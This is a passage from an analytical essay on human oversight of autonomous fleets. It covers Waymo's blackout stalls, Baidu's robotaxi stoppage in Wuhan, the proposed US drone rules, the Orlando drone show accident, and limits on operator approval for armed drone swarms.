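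A poor data link may have added to the delays. The power cut disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo later blamed the surge in requests and did not mention the network. The cause matters because extra operators can't help a car they can't reach. This concern came up again in March 2026, when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan.

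Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, suggested another possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He described poor systems for sorting and assigning requests as an industry-wide problem, and warned that they could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone. He also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a row and an operator helps the one at the back, that car still can't move. The operator has used 30 seconds and may have to help it again later.

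Smith argued that companies may find such jams hard to clear if they treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. A system that tracked the whole street could send the front car's request to an operator first. It could also detect that hundreds of requests had the same cause and have one person decide how all the cars in the district should treat dark signals. That would resemble the plays in the DARPA exercises, where one order covered many robots. But a wrong decision would then affect every car in the district.

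Smith also questioned whether a car that stops and waits in a traffic lane should be called Level 4. He argued that Level 3 may be more accurate if the car pauses where a human driver wouldn't. He has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, under which stopping in the middle of a junction might no longer qualify.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Extra operators help most in the example, but only if they can start within minutes. Members of the public reported the first stalled car moments after the blackout began. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis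 if necessary. This requires no reserve staff, but cars that have already stopped will still need help.

### What Waymo changed

Within days, Waymo said it was updating the whole fleet so that cars would have information about regional power cuts and could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the hearing on 2 March 2026, it had also revised its procedures for outages, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents but could not give a number.

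Telling the cars about power cuts is probably the most efficient of these changes, because it prevents many requests from being sent. However, it helps only with a type of emergency that Waymo has already experienced. Sorting requests by urgency should help in a wider range of emergencies, particularly if fire crews' calls go ahead of routine requests.

San Francisco's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from a fire without anyone having to read the message first. Waymo's representative said he could not promise that at the hearing.

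On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The unusual size of the December blackout therefore does not fully explain the hotline's slow answers.

### Later emergencies

The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. This was a different kind of failure from December's because it involved only one car, but it had a similar effect on the emergency crew.

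The Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco were a larger test. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. The incident registry The Machine Record reported in *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) that dozens were stuck near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. More operators or better advice could not have moved cars with flat batteries, so tow trucks had to remove them. The company would have needed to keep cars out of the area or bring them back while they still had enough charge, which it could have planned because the fireworks, unlike a power cut, were scheduled.

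The mayor then asked the state for new standards, including proof that robotaxis could cope with large crowds and unusual traffic. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reported that California congressman Kevin Mullin was proposing a federal bill that would require emergency response plans and 24-hour hotlines, and would let officials close areas to driverless cars. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders.

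In November, several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again, this time in floods up to three feet (about 90 centimetres) deep, as Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reported. Neither the fireworks nor the floods involved a citywide failure of traffic lights, so they did not test the power-cut update, but they showed that groups of cars could still get stuck for other reasons. Waymo was operating far more widely by then. Its deployments had reached 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

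People outside Waymo can't easily judge whether its response has improved. In January, the company declined to tell state officials how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It later released the total number of stops, 1,593, but claimed confidentiality for the detailed records, which would show where each car stopped and for how long. San Francisco has asked the state to make those records public. The total alone doesn't show whether most stops lasted three minutes or hundreds of cars blocked junctions for half an hour, and the city would need to prepare very differently for each.

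## Baidu's stopped robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's operators received more requests than they could answer. Three months later, in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, Baidu's operators may have had no working connection to their cars. Baidu, best known for its search engine, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go (萝卜快跑). Wuhan is the service's largest deployment in China.

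### The evening of 31 March

Late on Tuesday 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began reporting to police that Apollo Go cars were stuck in the middle of the road. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cited a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. A July article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put it at about 80 to 100. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so roughly a tenth of the local fleet stopped. It is unclear why the rest were not affected. Some were probably parked or charging, or the fault may have reached only part of the fleet.

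Cars stood at junctions and on the second and third ring roads, some in a middle lane with their hazard lights flashing and traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but several passengers were afraid to step out and called the police.

One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*) that a 20-minute journey had taken nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

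The help button worked differently for other people. One passenger saw an on-screen message promising staff in five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said it was fine to get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. That passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and the rescue staff still did not come. Such an unreliable button is a poor last resort, especially for people who can't safely leave the car.

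The police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, and the July article described several such collisions. Their number and severity are uncertain because the evidence comes from videos and press accounts.

### What the police confirmed

Early on 1 April, Wuhan's traffic police gave "system failure" as their preliminary explanation and said the investigation was continuing. That could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the mobile network connecting them.

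The July article reported, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. Other evidence supports this. Apollo Go blamed the network in a recorded message that night, as did at least one of its agents. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. But Zhu inferred this from so many cars stopping together, and the customer service agents may have known little about the cause. A lost connection is therefore the best available explanation, but it is not an official finding.

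If the July account is right, stopping in the lane was the cars' emergency protocol, and The Next Web was wrong to write that they "did not activate an emergency protocol".

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish the results of its investigation and the company's corrections. FintecDaily reported that by 5 September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Apollo Go had, however, updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a car, and the 18 August version lists network faults, lost communications and power failures as known risks. The notice may help the company in a dispute with a passenger, but it does not show whether the same fault could stop the cars again.

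### A safe stop in an unsafe place

Stopping when the link fails is arguably reasonable for a single car. Without a link, a driverless car can't request help, and nobody can correct its mistakes. A stopped car can't drive into anything. It has also reached a minimal risk condition by California's definition, so the car may have followed its own rule exactly.

Stopping keeps a robotaxi from hitting anyone, but on a ring road it creates a risk that vehicles behind will hit the robotaxi. Suppose a driver following a lorry at 80 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard. The driver needs about 70 metres to stop. If the lorry swerves and reveals a stationary robotaxi 40 metres ahead, the driver will hit it at about 70 km/h.

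The rule also becomes more dangerous as more cars follow it at once. A recovery crew can drive up to one stopped car blocking one lane, but dozens stopped on the same ring roads cause traffic jams that delay the crews too.

Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. In principle, a Level 4 car should be able to find a hard shoulder or the next exit even after losing the link. Lu's car did eventually pull off, which suggests that at least one of the cars could still drive. A car pulling over without the link would travel for perhaps a minute or two with nobody able to intervene, but on a fast road that seems safer than leaving a passenger in a middle lane for an hour or more.

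### When the failed link is also the means of control

When the link to a car breaks, remote operators have only its last reported position. They can't drive the car remotely or give it advice, and engineers can't send it a software correction.

The Next Web argued that Waymo's remote staff make the difference between "inconvenience and entrapment" in such an outage. This is unconvincing, because Waymo's operators would lose contact with the cars in the same way, and having remote staff did not keep the cars moving in San Francisco. The outcome would depend on what the cars do when nobody can reach them.

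A backup link helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one. A second SIM card from another mobile operator can keep a car connected if one network fails, but it doesn't help if both connections lead to the same Baidu server and that server crashes. A spare server would help then, but not if the car has no signal. An analyst who spoke to Wang therefore called for a review of the backups at every level, from the car to the communication links and the backend.

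Passengers could open the doors themselves without the link, and traffic police reached some of those who were stuck.

### How often a common cause stops the whole fleet

The number of cars that stopped is evidence of a common-cause failure, even without an official finding. If each car failed independently, once in every 10,000 hours of operation (an invented figure), a fleet of 1,000 would have about one failure every ten hours. The chance of 100 failing in the same evening would be negligible.

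Now suppose that 1% of each car's failures come from something all the cars share, such as a server, a map or a software update. Each car then suffers a shared failure once in a million hours. Since a shared failure stops every car at the same moment, the whole fleet also stops once in a million hours:

fleet stoppages per hour = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about once in 114 years. If the shared portion is 10%, it is about once in 11 years. The table assumes that all 1,000 cars run day and night.

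| Failures with a shared cause | Cars that stop separately, per year | Whole fleet stops |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 876 | Never |
| 1% | 867 | Once in 114 years |
| 10% | 788 | Once in 11 years |

Each car is equally reliable in all three rows. A company that published only its failures per car or per mile would therefore report the same figure whether its fleet could never stop together or was likely to within about a decade. A regulator would have to know what the failures have in common to judge that risk.

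Adding operators doesn't change the 114-year or 11-year figure, because the formula doesn't include the number of people on duty. Extra recovery crews can shorten a stoppage once it has begun. If each crew needs half an hour per car, 20 crews take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars, and 40 crews take half that. On an ordinary day, with two or three cars stopping separately, most of those crews would have nothing to do, so their cost would be hard to justify.

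Dividing the fleet limits the damage more cheaply. If four groups of 250 cars use separate servers and receive updates on different days, and a shared failure stops only one group, each group still stops once in 11 years at the 10% rate. Some group stops about every three years, but the other 750 cars keep running. The average number of stopped cars stays the same, but each failure stops 250 cars instead of 1,000. The groups must be fully separate, however, because if all four depend on one mobile network, they will still stop together when it fails.

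Real stoppages are more complicated than this, since the one in Wuhan seems to have spared most of the fleet. But the city's history gives some reason to doubt the lower rates, and once in 11 years looks optimistic. FintecDaily lists two earlier incidents: several Apollo Go cars stopped and blocked traffic in July 2024, and a map fault suspended the service that August. A fault in a map that every car uses is also a common cause.

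### Permits and the return to service

Apollo Go's customer service first told Wang that the service had resumed, but confirmed on 1 April that it had stopped taking orders across Wuhan. Later that month, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension stopped companies from adding robotaxis, beginning new tests or expanding to another city. The sources also said that three national agencies told local governments at a meeting to review their own oversight of these services.

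Existing services elsewhere continued, and Pony AI and a smaller rival, WeRide, said theirs were running normally. The freeze therefore limited how many more cars a future fault could stop, but did not make a fault less likely in the fleets already on the road. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

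*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the authorisations were in force again by 23 July. Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in early August in the three districts of Caidian, Hanyang and the economic development zone. Passengers in the development zone ordered cars and completed their trips, but people who ordered one in Caidian waited a long time without getting it. As of early September, the service was concentrated on the outskirts and avoided the busy centre. This was a sensible way to restart, because a stopped car does less harm on a quiet road, but it does not show that Baidu has fixed the fault.

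### China's mandatory standard

China had already begun work on a compulsory safety standard for self-driving cars in 2025. The final version, GB 44721-2026, was approved on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It covers Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles, which must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard that also dealt with what a car should do when it can't continue, according to the scope in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

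The standard's minimal risk strategy bears directly on Wuhan. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, explains that the strategy is meant to make a Level 4 car move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic and stop there. The middle lane of a ring road would not qualify as such an area.

The approval draft, completed in June, also addressed lost connections. 凤凰网科技 reported in July that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft required a car's onboard system to respond sensibly and not leave the problem to a remote operator. TechNode confirms that the published final text covers remote assistance but doesn't give the clause, and Sun's summary doesn't mention lost connections, so neither shows whether the requirement was kept. A similar rule appears in a draft standard for automated parking that the industry ministry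 published in October. According to 天极网's *泊车拟立最严新规* (2026), Level 4 cars may have remote assistance but may not rely on it to drive.

Regulators will check compliance by reviewing the manufacturer's safety management and documents and by testing vehicles, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A simple test would be to cut a car's data connection on a busy test track and see where it stops. That would check the car's fallback, but not whether one server fault can trigger the fallback in 1,000 cars. Baidu's Apollo business helped draft the standard, so its experience in Wuhan may have informed the text, but it also had a commercial interest in what the rules required.

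Other measures deal with the aftermath. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a planned system in which vehicles and companies would send data on safety incidents to a national platform. Investigators could then rely less on what a company chooses to disclose. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would let authorities order manufacturers to suspend automated driving systems that endanger traffic.

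Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, normally require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Even one officer per car would not help if the car's data link failed. The rules also require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, which does not depend on the link. After a stoppage on the scale of Wuhan's, a company would have to send staff to about 100 cars in that time.

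## Delivery drones and drone shows in the United States

In the United States, a drone pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time under Part 107, the federal rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Flying two or more at once requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Waymo, by contrast, can choose how many operators to put on duty for its cars.

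Part 107 also makes one pilot answerable for the flight. The eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* gives this pilot final authority over the drone. The pilot must make sure the drone poses no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason.

A pilot with one drone can meet that duty largely by watching it, but a pilot with 500 can't watch them all and has to rely on software and checks before take-off. Waivers add some paperwork. For example, one FAA waiver requires a copy of it at the control station and current lists of the pilots and drones involved. The lists help an investigator find out who was flying, but they don't help the pilot control the drones.

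### How delivery companies removed the observers

According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a company that delivers parcels by drone beyond the pilot's sight must complete five phases of certification as an air carrier and obtain an exemption or waiver for those flights.

An important step for Alphabet's Wing and its rival Zipline was getting permission to fly without visual observers, who stand along a route and watch the sky for other aircraft. If a ten-mile route needs an observer every two miles, about five people must watch it, however many drones the pilot can handle. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reported that Zipline could drop its observers in Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas. By August 2024, both companies had permission to fly without observers in the same airspace around Dallas, according to The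 Robot Report's *FAA allows Wing and Zipline to take BVLOS flights over Dallas* (2024).

Automation took over the observers' work. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their position by a radio system called ADS-B. According to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*, Wing uses these signals to check for traffic and then relies on detect-and-avoid technology during the flight. Companies share planned routes through traffic-management software to keep their drones apart. In a statement quoted by Drone News Africa, the FAA said that the industry manages this airspace under the agency's oversight.

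The pilot doesn't have to be nearby either. UPS's drone airline, UPS Flight Forward, told the FAA that it planned to move its pilots from the launch sites to a centre in Kentucky, from which they would run flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The ratio of drones to pilots is still set in each company's own authorisation, and none of these approvals set a national one.

### What the operator still does

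Software routes the drones and keeps them apart, so the operator of a delivery fleet mainly releases flights, watches for exceptions, and orders drones to hold, return or land. For example, if a medical helicopter is about to land at a road accident beneath a delivery route, the operator can delay launches, tell the nearest drone in the air to hold, and send the others back.

Overseeing delivery drones might take very little effort on a quiet day. If one operator oversees 20 drones that each make three flights an hour, and one flight in 100 needs a decision, the operator makes a decision about every 100 minutes. That is a far lighter workload than the DARPA commanders had.

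A thunderstorm is harder, because all 20 drones may need to come back together. If the base has four landing pads and each drone occupies one for a minute, the last four drones wait four minutes. Any drone without enough battery to wait its turn has to land somewhere else. The operator can order the recall with one tap, but whether it works depends on the pads and batteries. A company could test this by recalling a full fleet without warning and counting how many drones fail to reach the base.

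### Supervisors and coordinators instead of pilots

*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (FAA, 2025) proposes a general rule, known in the industry as Part 108, to replace many of these individual approvals. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the proposed rule as performance-based, meaning it focuses on the results companies must achieve and leaves much of the method to them.

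Part 108 would not require anyone to hold a pilot's certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs instead. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, while flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. The FAA uses "operator" to mean the company running the operation.

Citing the proposal's preamble, the drone news site DroneXL (2025) reported that a coordinator would need five hours of recent experience with the model of drone and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Fourteen hours is a very long shift for a job that is largely watching for rare problems, given Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

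Under what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to change a drone's speed, height or heading, but they also could not fly it by hand with a stick or throttle. This is sensible for a fleet, because a coordinator who started flying one of ten drones by hand would neglect the other nine and would probably be out of practice. However, it leaves the coordinator with few options if a drone misjudges an obstacle close to the ground, where a change of heading may not be precise enough.

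The proposal would even let some drones fly with nobody monitoring them, provided the manufacturer's instructions don't call for a coordinator and the FAA accepts those instructions. The supervisor would still have final authority, but might learn about a problem only after the flight. Under the working definition of control used here, the company would keep the power to authorise flights but lose most of its power to see what the drones were doing and intervene.

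The FAA argues that responsibility should move from individuals to organisations because these drones depend more on technology than on a pilot's skill. This would help after an accident, because a company could not easily blame a coordinator for a fault in its planning software. But staff would have no FAA certificate to lose, which may make it harder for them to refuse a manager who wants more flights. The company would have to record who it assigned to each flight, so investigators could at least identify those staff.

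### Fleet limits and operator ratios

Companies could fly under either a permit or a certificate. Permits would be quicker to obtain and last two years, but each would cover only one type of work and limit the fleet. The table gives DroneXL's figures for five of the eight types. The FAA would grade areas by population density, from Category 1 for the least dense to Category 5 for the densest.

| Type of permit | Active aircraft | Maximum weight | Densest area allowed |
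|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Package delivery | Up to 100 | 55 lb (25 kg) | Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | Fewer than 25 | 110 lb (50 kg) | Category 3 |
| Demonstrations | Fewer than 50 | 110 lb (50 kg) | Category 2 |
| Farming | Up to 10 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | Category 1 |
| Training | Fewer than 10 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | Category 1 |

Category 3 includes suburbs, where the FAA expects permit holders to make most of their deliveries, according to Supply Chain Dive. Operators could fly the heaviest drones only in small fleets over the least populated areas.

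A certificate would remove the limit on fleet size, but the company would need a training programme, assessments of its communications and of the risk to people on the ground, and a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing hazards). The FAA would also review its plans more thoroughly.

These limits don't determine how many drones one person may supervise, so a company with 100 drones might employ 20 coordinators or two. DroneXL reported that the manufacturer's operating instructions would state how many aircraft one coordinator could supervise, whereas the FAA says in its fact sheet that it will evaluate case by case any proposals to fly multiple drones. The two accounts are consistent if the manufacturer gives a maximum and the FAA decides whether a particular company may use it.

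That second decision matters a lot because a manufacturer may know how often its drone needs help, but it can't know how many helicopters cross a customer's delivery area or how often storms arrive there. It also has a commercial reason to favour a high number. Wing and Zipline design their own drones, so each would be setting a limit on its own staffing.

The proposed flight test would not give the FAA much evidence for a high ratio. A drone would have to fly for 150 hours without a failure that leads to unsafe conditions. Suppose such failures really happened once every 50 hours, at random. The expected number in 150 hours would be three, and the chance of having none would be

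e^(−150/50) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A drone that bad would therefore usually fail the test, but one that had a failure every 100 hours would pass 22% of the time. A hundred such drones in the air would have about one failure an hour. Good manufacturers will do much better, and the proposal also requires backup power and propulsion. Still, the FAA would need records from many more flight hours before it could rely on one coordinator to handle a large fleet.

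### Who gives way

The dispute that has drawn the most attention is over right of way between drones and crewed aircraft. Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, they would still give way to those that broadcast their position by ADS-B, but crewed aircraft that don't would have to give way to drones. According to DroneXL, this change would not apply near airports or in busy airspace.

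NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Daleo reported in the aviation magazine FLYING that groups representing private and airline pilots share the concern.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a crop-spraying plane flying at 120 knots meets a drone head-on, with the drone flying at the proposed maximum of 87 knots. They approach each other at about 106 metres per second, so a pilot who spots the drone 500 metres ahead has less than five seconds to recognise it and turn. A small delivery drone may be hard to see even at that distance. The flight coordinator is unlikely to help, because a plane that doesn't broadcast its position may not appear on the coordinator's screen.

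The FAA responds that drones would automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position and would stay out of airport traffic. This leaves the objection about other aircraft largely unanswered. More crewed aircraft could carry broadcasting equipment, and when the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026, it considered comments on that option and on who should pay for it.

Supporters make a broader case for the rule. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry association AUVSI, argues that the patchwork of waivers has slowed innovation and kept services small. In FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford compared the present situation to the Wild West and said it would be better to have a common standard and check that companies follow it. These are good reasons to have a general rule, but they don't show that a pilot without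 ADS-B should have to avoid a drone. Some drone companies also had doubts about compliance, and one executive asked Aerospace America what equipment they were supposed to use to stay out of the way.

In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, objects that the proposal leaves "adequate communications coverage" undefined. If a company considered 95% coverage adequate, a drone on a 20-minute flight could be out of the coordinator's reach for a minute.

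### The delayed final rule

The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) blamed the argument over right of way. The agency sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before a statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The text was not public, so its provisions on coordinators and right of way may differ from those the FAA proposed.

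The FAA has said that deliveries will stay under Part 135 until it issues the final rule and completes other preparatory work. In November 2026, it was still approving long-distance flights through individual waivers. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reported that one waiver allowed Skyways to fly from Louisiana to an offshore Shell platform.

### The Orlando drone show

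In drone shows, one pilot already controls hundreds of aircraft. The shows normally take place within the pilot's sight, so they can operate under Part 107 with a waiver. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a Christmas show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, for thousands of spectators. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what went wrong.

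The crew had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, in a grid beside the lake. About five did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show, then restarted the fleet. Every drone's status turned green except for two. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and started the countdown.

The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones were supposed to rise in even layers but rose unevenly. As they lit up and moved into their first picture, they shifted position and height and began to collide. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone struck a boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. He was seven and needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

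Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, police found another, and about five probably sank in the lake. That makes roughly 48, or nearly a tenth of the fleet.

The crew had made two other mistakes, both of which reduced the safety area between the drones and the audience. They had rotated the show's position by 7°, which shifts a drone by about 12 metres if it is 100 metres from the centre of rotation. They had also set the geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

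The rotation is especially worrying because it affected both the show and its safeguard. The fence's position depended on the same alignment as the show, so the fence ended up too close to the audience. If the crew had marked the audience's position separately, on a fixed map, the software could have compared it with the fence's position and blocked the launch.

### What the pilot could see and do

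Before take-off, the pilot had almost 500 green indicators. These evidently did not confirm that the drones had the right flight paths, since the crew launched without sending the file. The first visible warning came when all the drones were already leaving the ground.

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and their data. He considered the steps needed to pause the show and land the drones, and decided that letting it continue was safest. The other drones finished their routine and landed without further incident.

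His decision to continue was defensible. Pausing would have left hundreds of drones hovering close together, some perhaps in the wrong places, and they would still have needed clear paths to the ground. Switching off the motors would have been worse, because a drone falling 50 metres would hit the ground at about 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Nobody knows what would have happened after a pause, so the uneventful landing doesn't prove that continuing was the safest choice. The incident does show that sending every aircraft the same order is a safe way to stop them only if each has somewhere safe to go.

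The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. The company proposed more time on site, more training for pilots, and a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to confirm every step before a show. The crew was still fixing its network five minutes before the start, so extra time would probably help. The call is a useful second check, but the person on the phone may have to rely on what the crew reports.

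Software could check the file more reliably. Each drone could send back a short code calculated from the flight paths in its memory, and the control station could block the launch unless every code matched the approved show. This would have caught the missing file but not the 7° rotation, because a drone can hold the correct file even when the crew has misaligned the show.

A staggered launch might have caught both problems. In Orlando, all the drones took off together, so the pilot could not see a few behave strangely before the others followed. If ten had taken off first and hovered while the software compared their positions with the plan and a fixed map, the crew could have kept the other 488 on the ground.

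## Armed drone swarms and human judgment over force

An army launches armed drones intending some of them to hit targets, whereas the crew in Orlando never meant a drone to hit anyone. The army's operators therefore also have to decide what the drones may attack and whether a person approves each attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC warns that people who use such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A drone that a soldier steers into a tank by video link falls outside this definition. A swarm may meet the definition or not, depending on its operator's orders.

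### What the operator decides before launch

Suppose a commander sends out 12 drones to stop artillery from shelling a town. Four carry only cameras, and the other eight carry one small warhead each. The order has to settle five things:

- **Area:** a strip of farmland 6 km long and 2 km wide.
- **Time:** 20 minutes, after which the remaining drones fly home.
- **Target type:** self-propelled guns, but not the lorries that supply them.
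- **Number of weapons:** at most four of the eight warheads.
- **Approval:** whether a drone that finds a gun attacks at once or sends a picture and waits for an answer.

The limit on area keeps the drones away from a village beside the farmland. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date, for example when a farmer drives in to harvest a field. The limit on target type protects the farmer only if the software can tell a combine harvester from a gun. If it can't, the drones could still destroy four harvesters before reaching the cap on weapons.

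Approving each strike lets a person use information that arrives after launch, such as a picture of children walking past the gun. But someone has to spend time on every target, whereas the other four limits need no further work once the drones are in the air.

### Three seconds for each strike

If each drone finds a possible target every five minutes on average, 100 drones send 20 requests a minute. An operator who does nothing else has three seconds for each. With *N* drones, the operator has 300/*N* seconds per request.

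| Drones | Requests per minute | Time for each request |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 4 | 15 seconds |
| 50 | 10 | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 20 | 3 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 0.6 seconds |

In three seconds, a person may recognise a vehicle in a clear picture but can hardly check whether it has already burnt out or whether civilians are nearby. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, one person can handle 20 drones. With 100 drones, the operator answers four requests a minute while 16 more join the queue. After three minutes, 48 requests are waiting and a new one waits 12 minutes, during which a lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 12 km.

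Five reviewers could answer 20 requests a minute on average, but they would still fall behind when requests arrive in bursts, as Waymo's operators did in the San Francisco blackout. Grouping requests saves more time. If eight guns stand in one field, the commander can approve all eight attacks at once, much as one play directed many robots in the DARPA exercises. However, if the commander misreads the situation, that one mistake can lead to eight wrong strikes.

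An operator under pressure may also approve everything. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report from a Dutch research project on drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that legal accountability can be reduced to a prompt the operator must confirm. The operator is still formally responsible but no longer has a practical way to object. The software also filters and ranks what appears on the screen, so even a careful reviewer sees only part of the evidence. Longo argues that after a wrong strike, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the system.

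Real targeting can already move quickly. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, gives a figure of nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many people can share such work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

### Jammed links and limits set in advance

Armed forces also object to requiring an operator's approval for each strike because the enemy can block it. A jammer near the guns can cut the radio link just when a drone needs permission to attack. One jammer then stops all the drones from attacking if they must have approval, but if they may attack on their own whenever the link drops, jamming removes the human check.

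Speed is the other part of the objection. An attacking drone first seen 500 metres away and flying at 150 km/h arrives in 12 seconds. If ten arrive together, a person defending against them has 1.2 seconds for each.

Supporters of human control can reply that the commander should exercise judgment before launch, by limiting the area, duration and targets. A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that each hour, in every 10 square kilometres, there appears one civilian vehicle that the software could mistake for a gun, and that the software misidentifies one in 100 of these vehicles.

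| Mission | Vehicles that could confuse the software | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 km² for 20 minutes | 0.4 | 1 in 250 missions |
| 100 km² for 3 hours | 30 | 3 in 10 missions |

The software is equally good in both missions, but the larger one produces 75 times as many mistakes. The smaller mission is safer but will find fewer guns.

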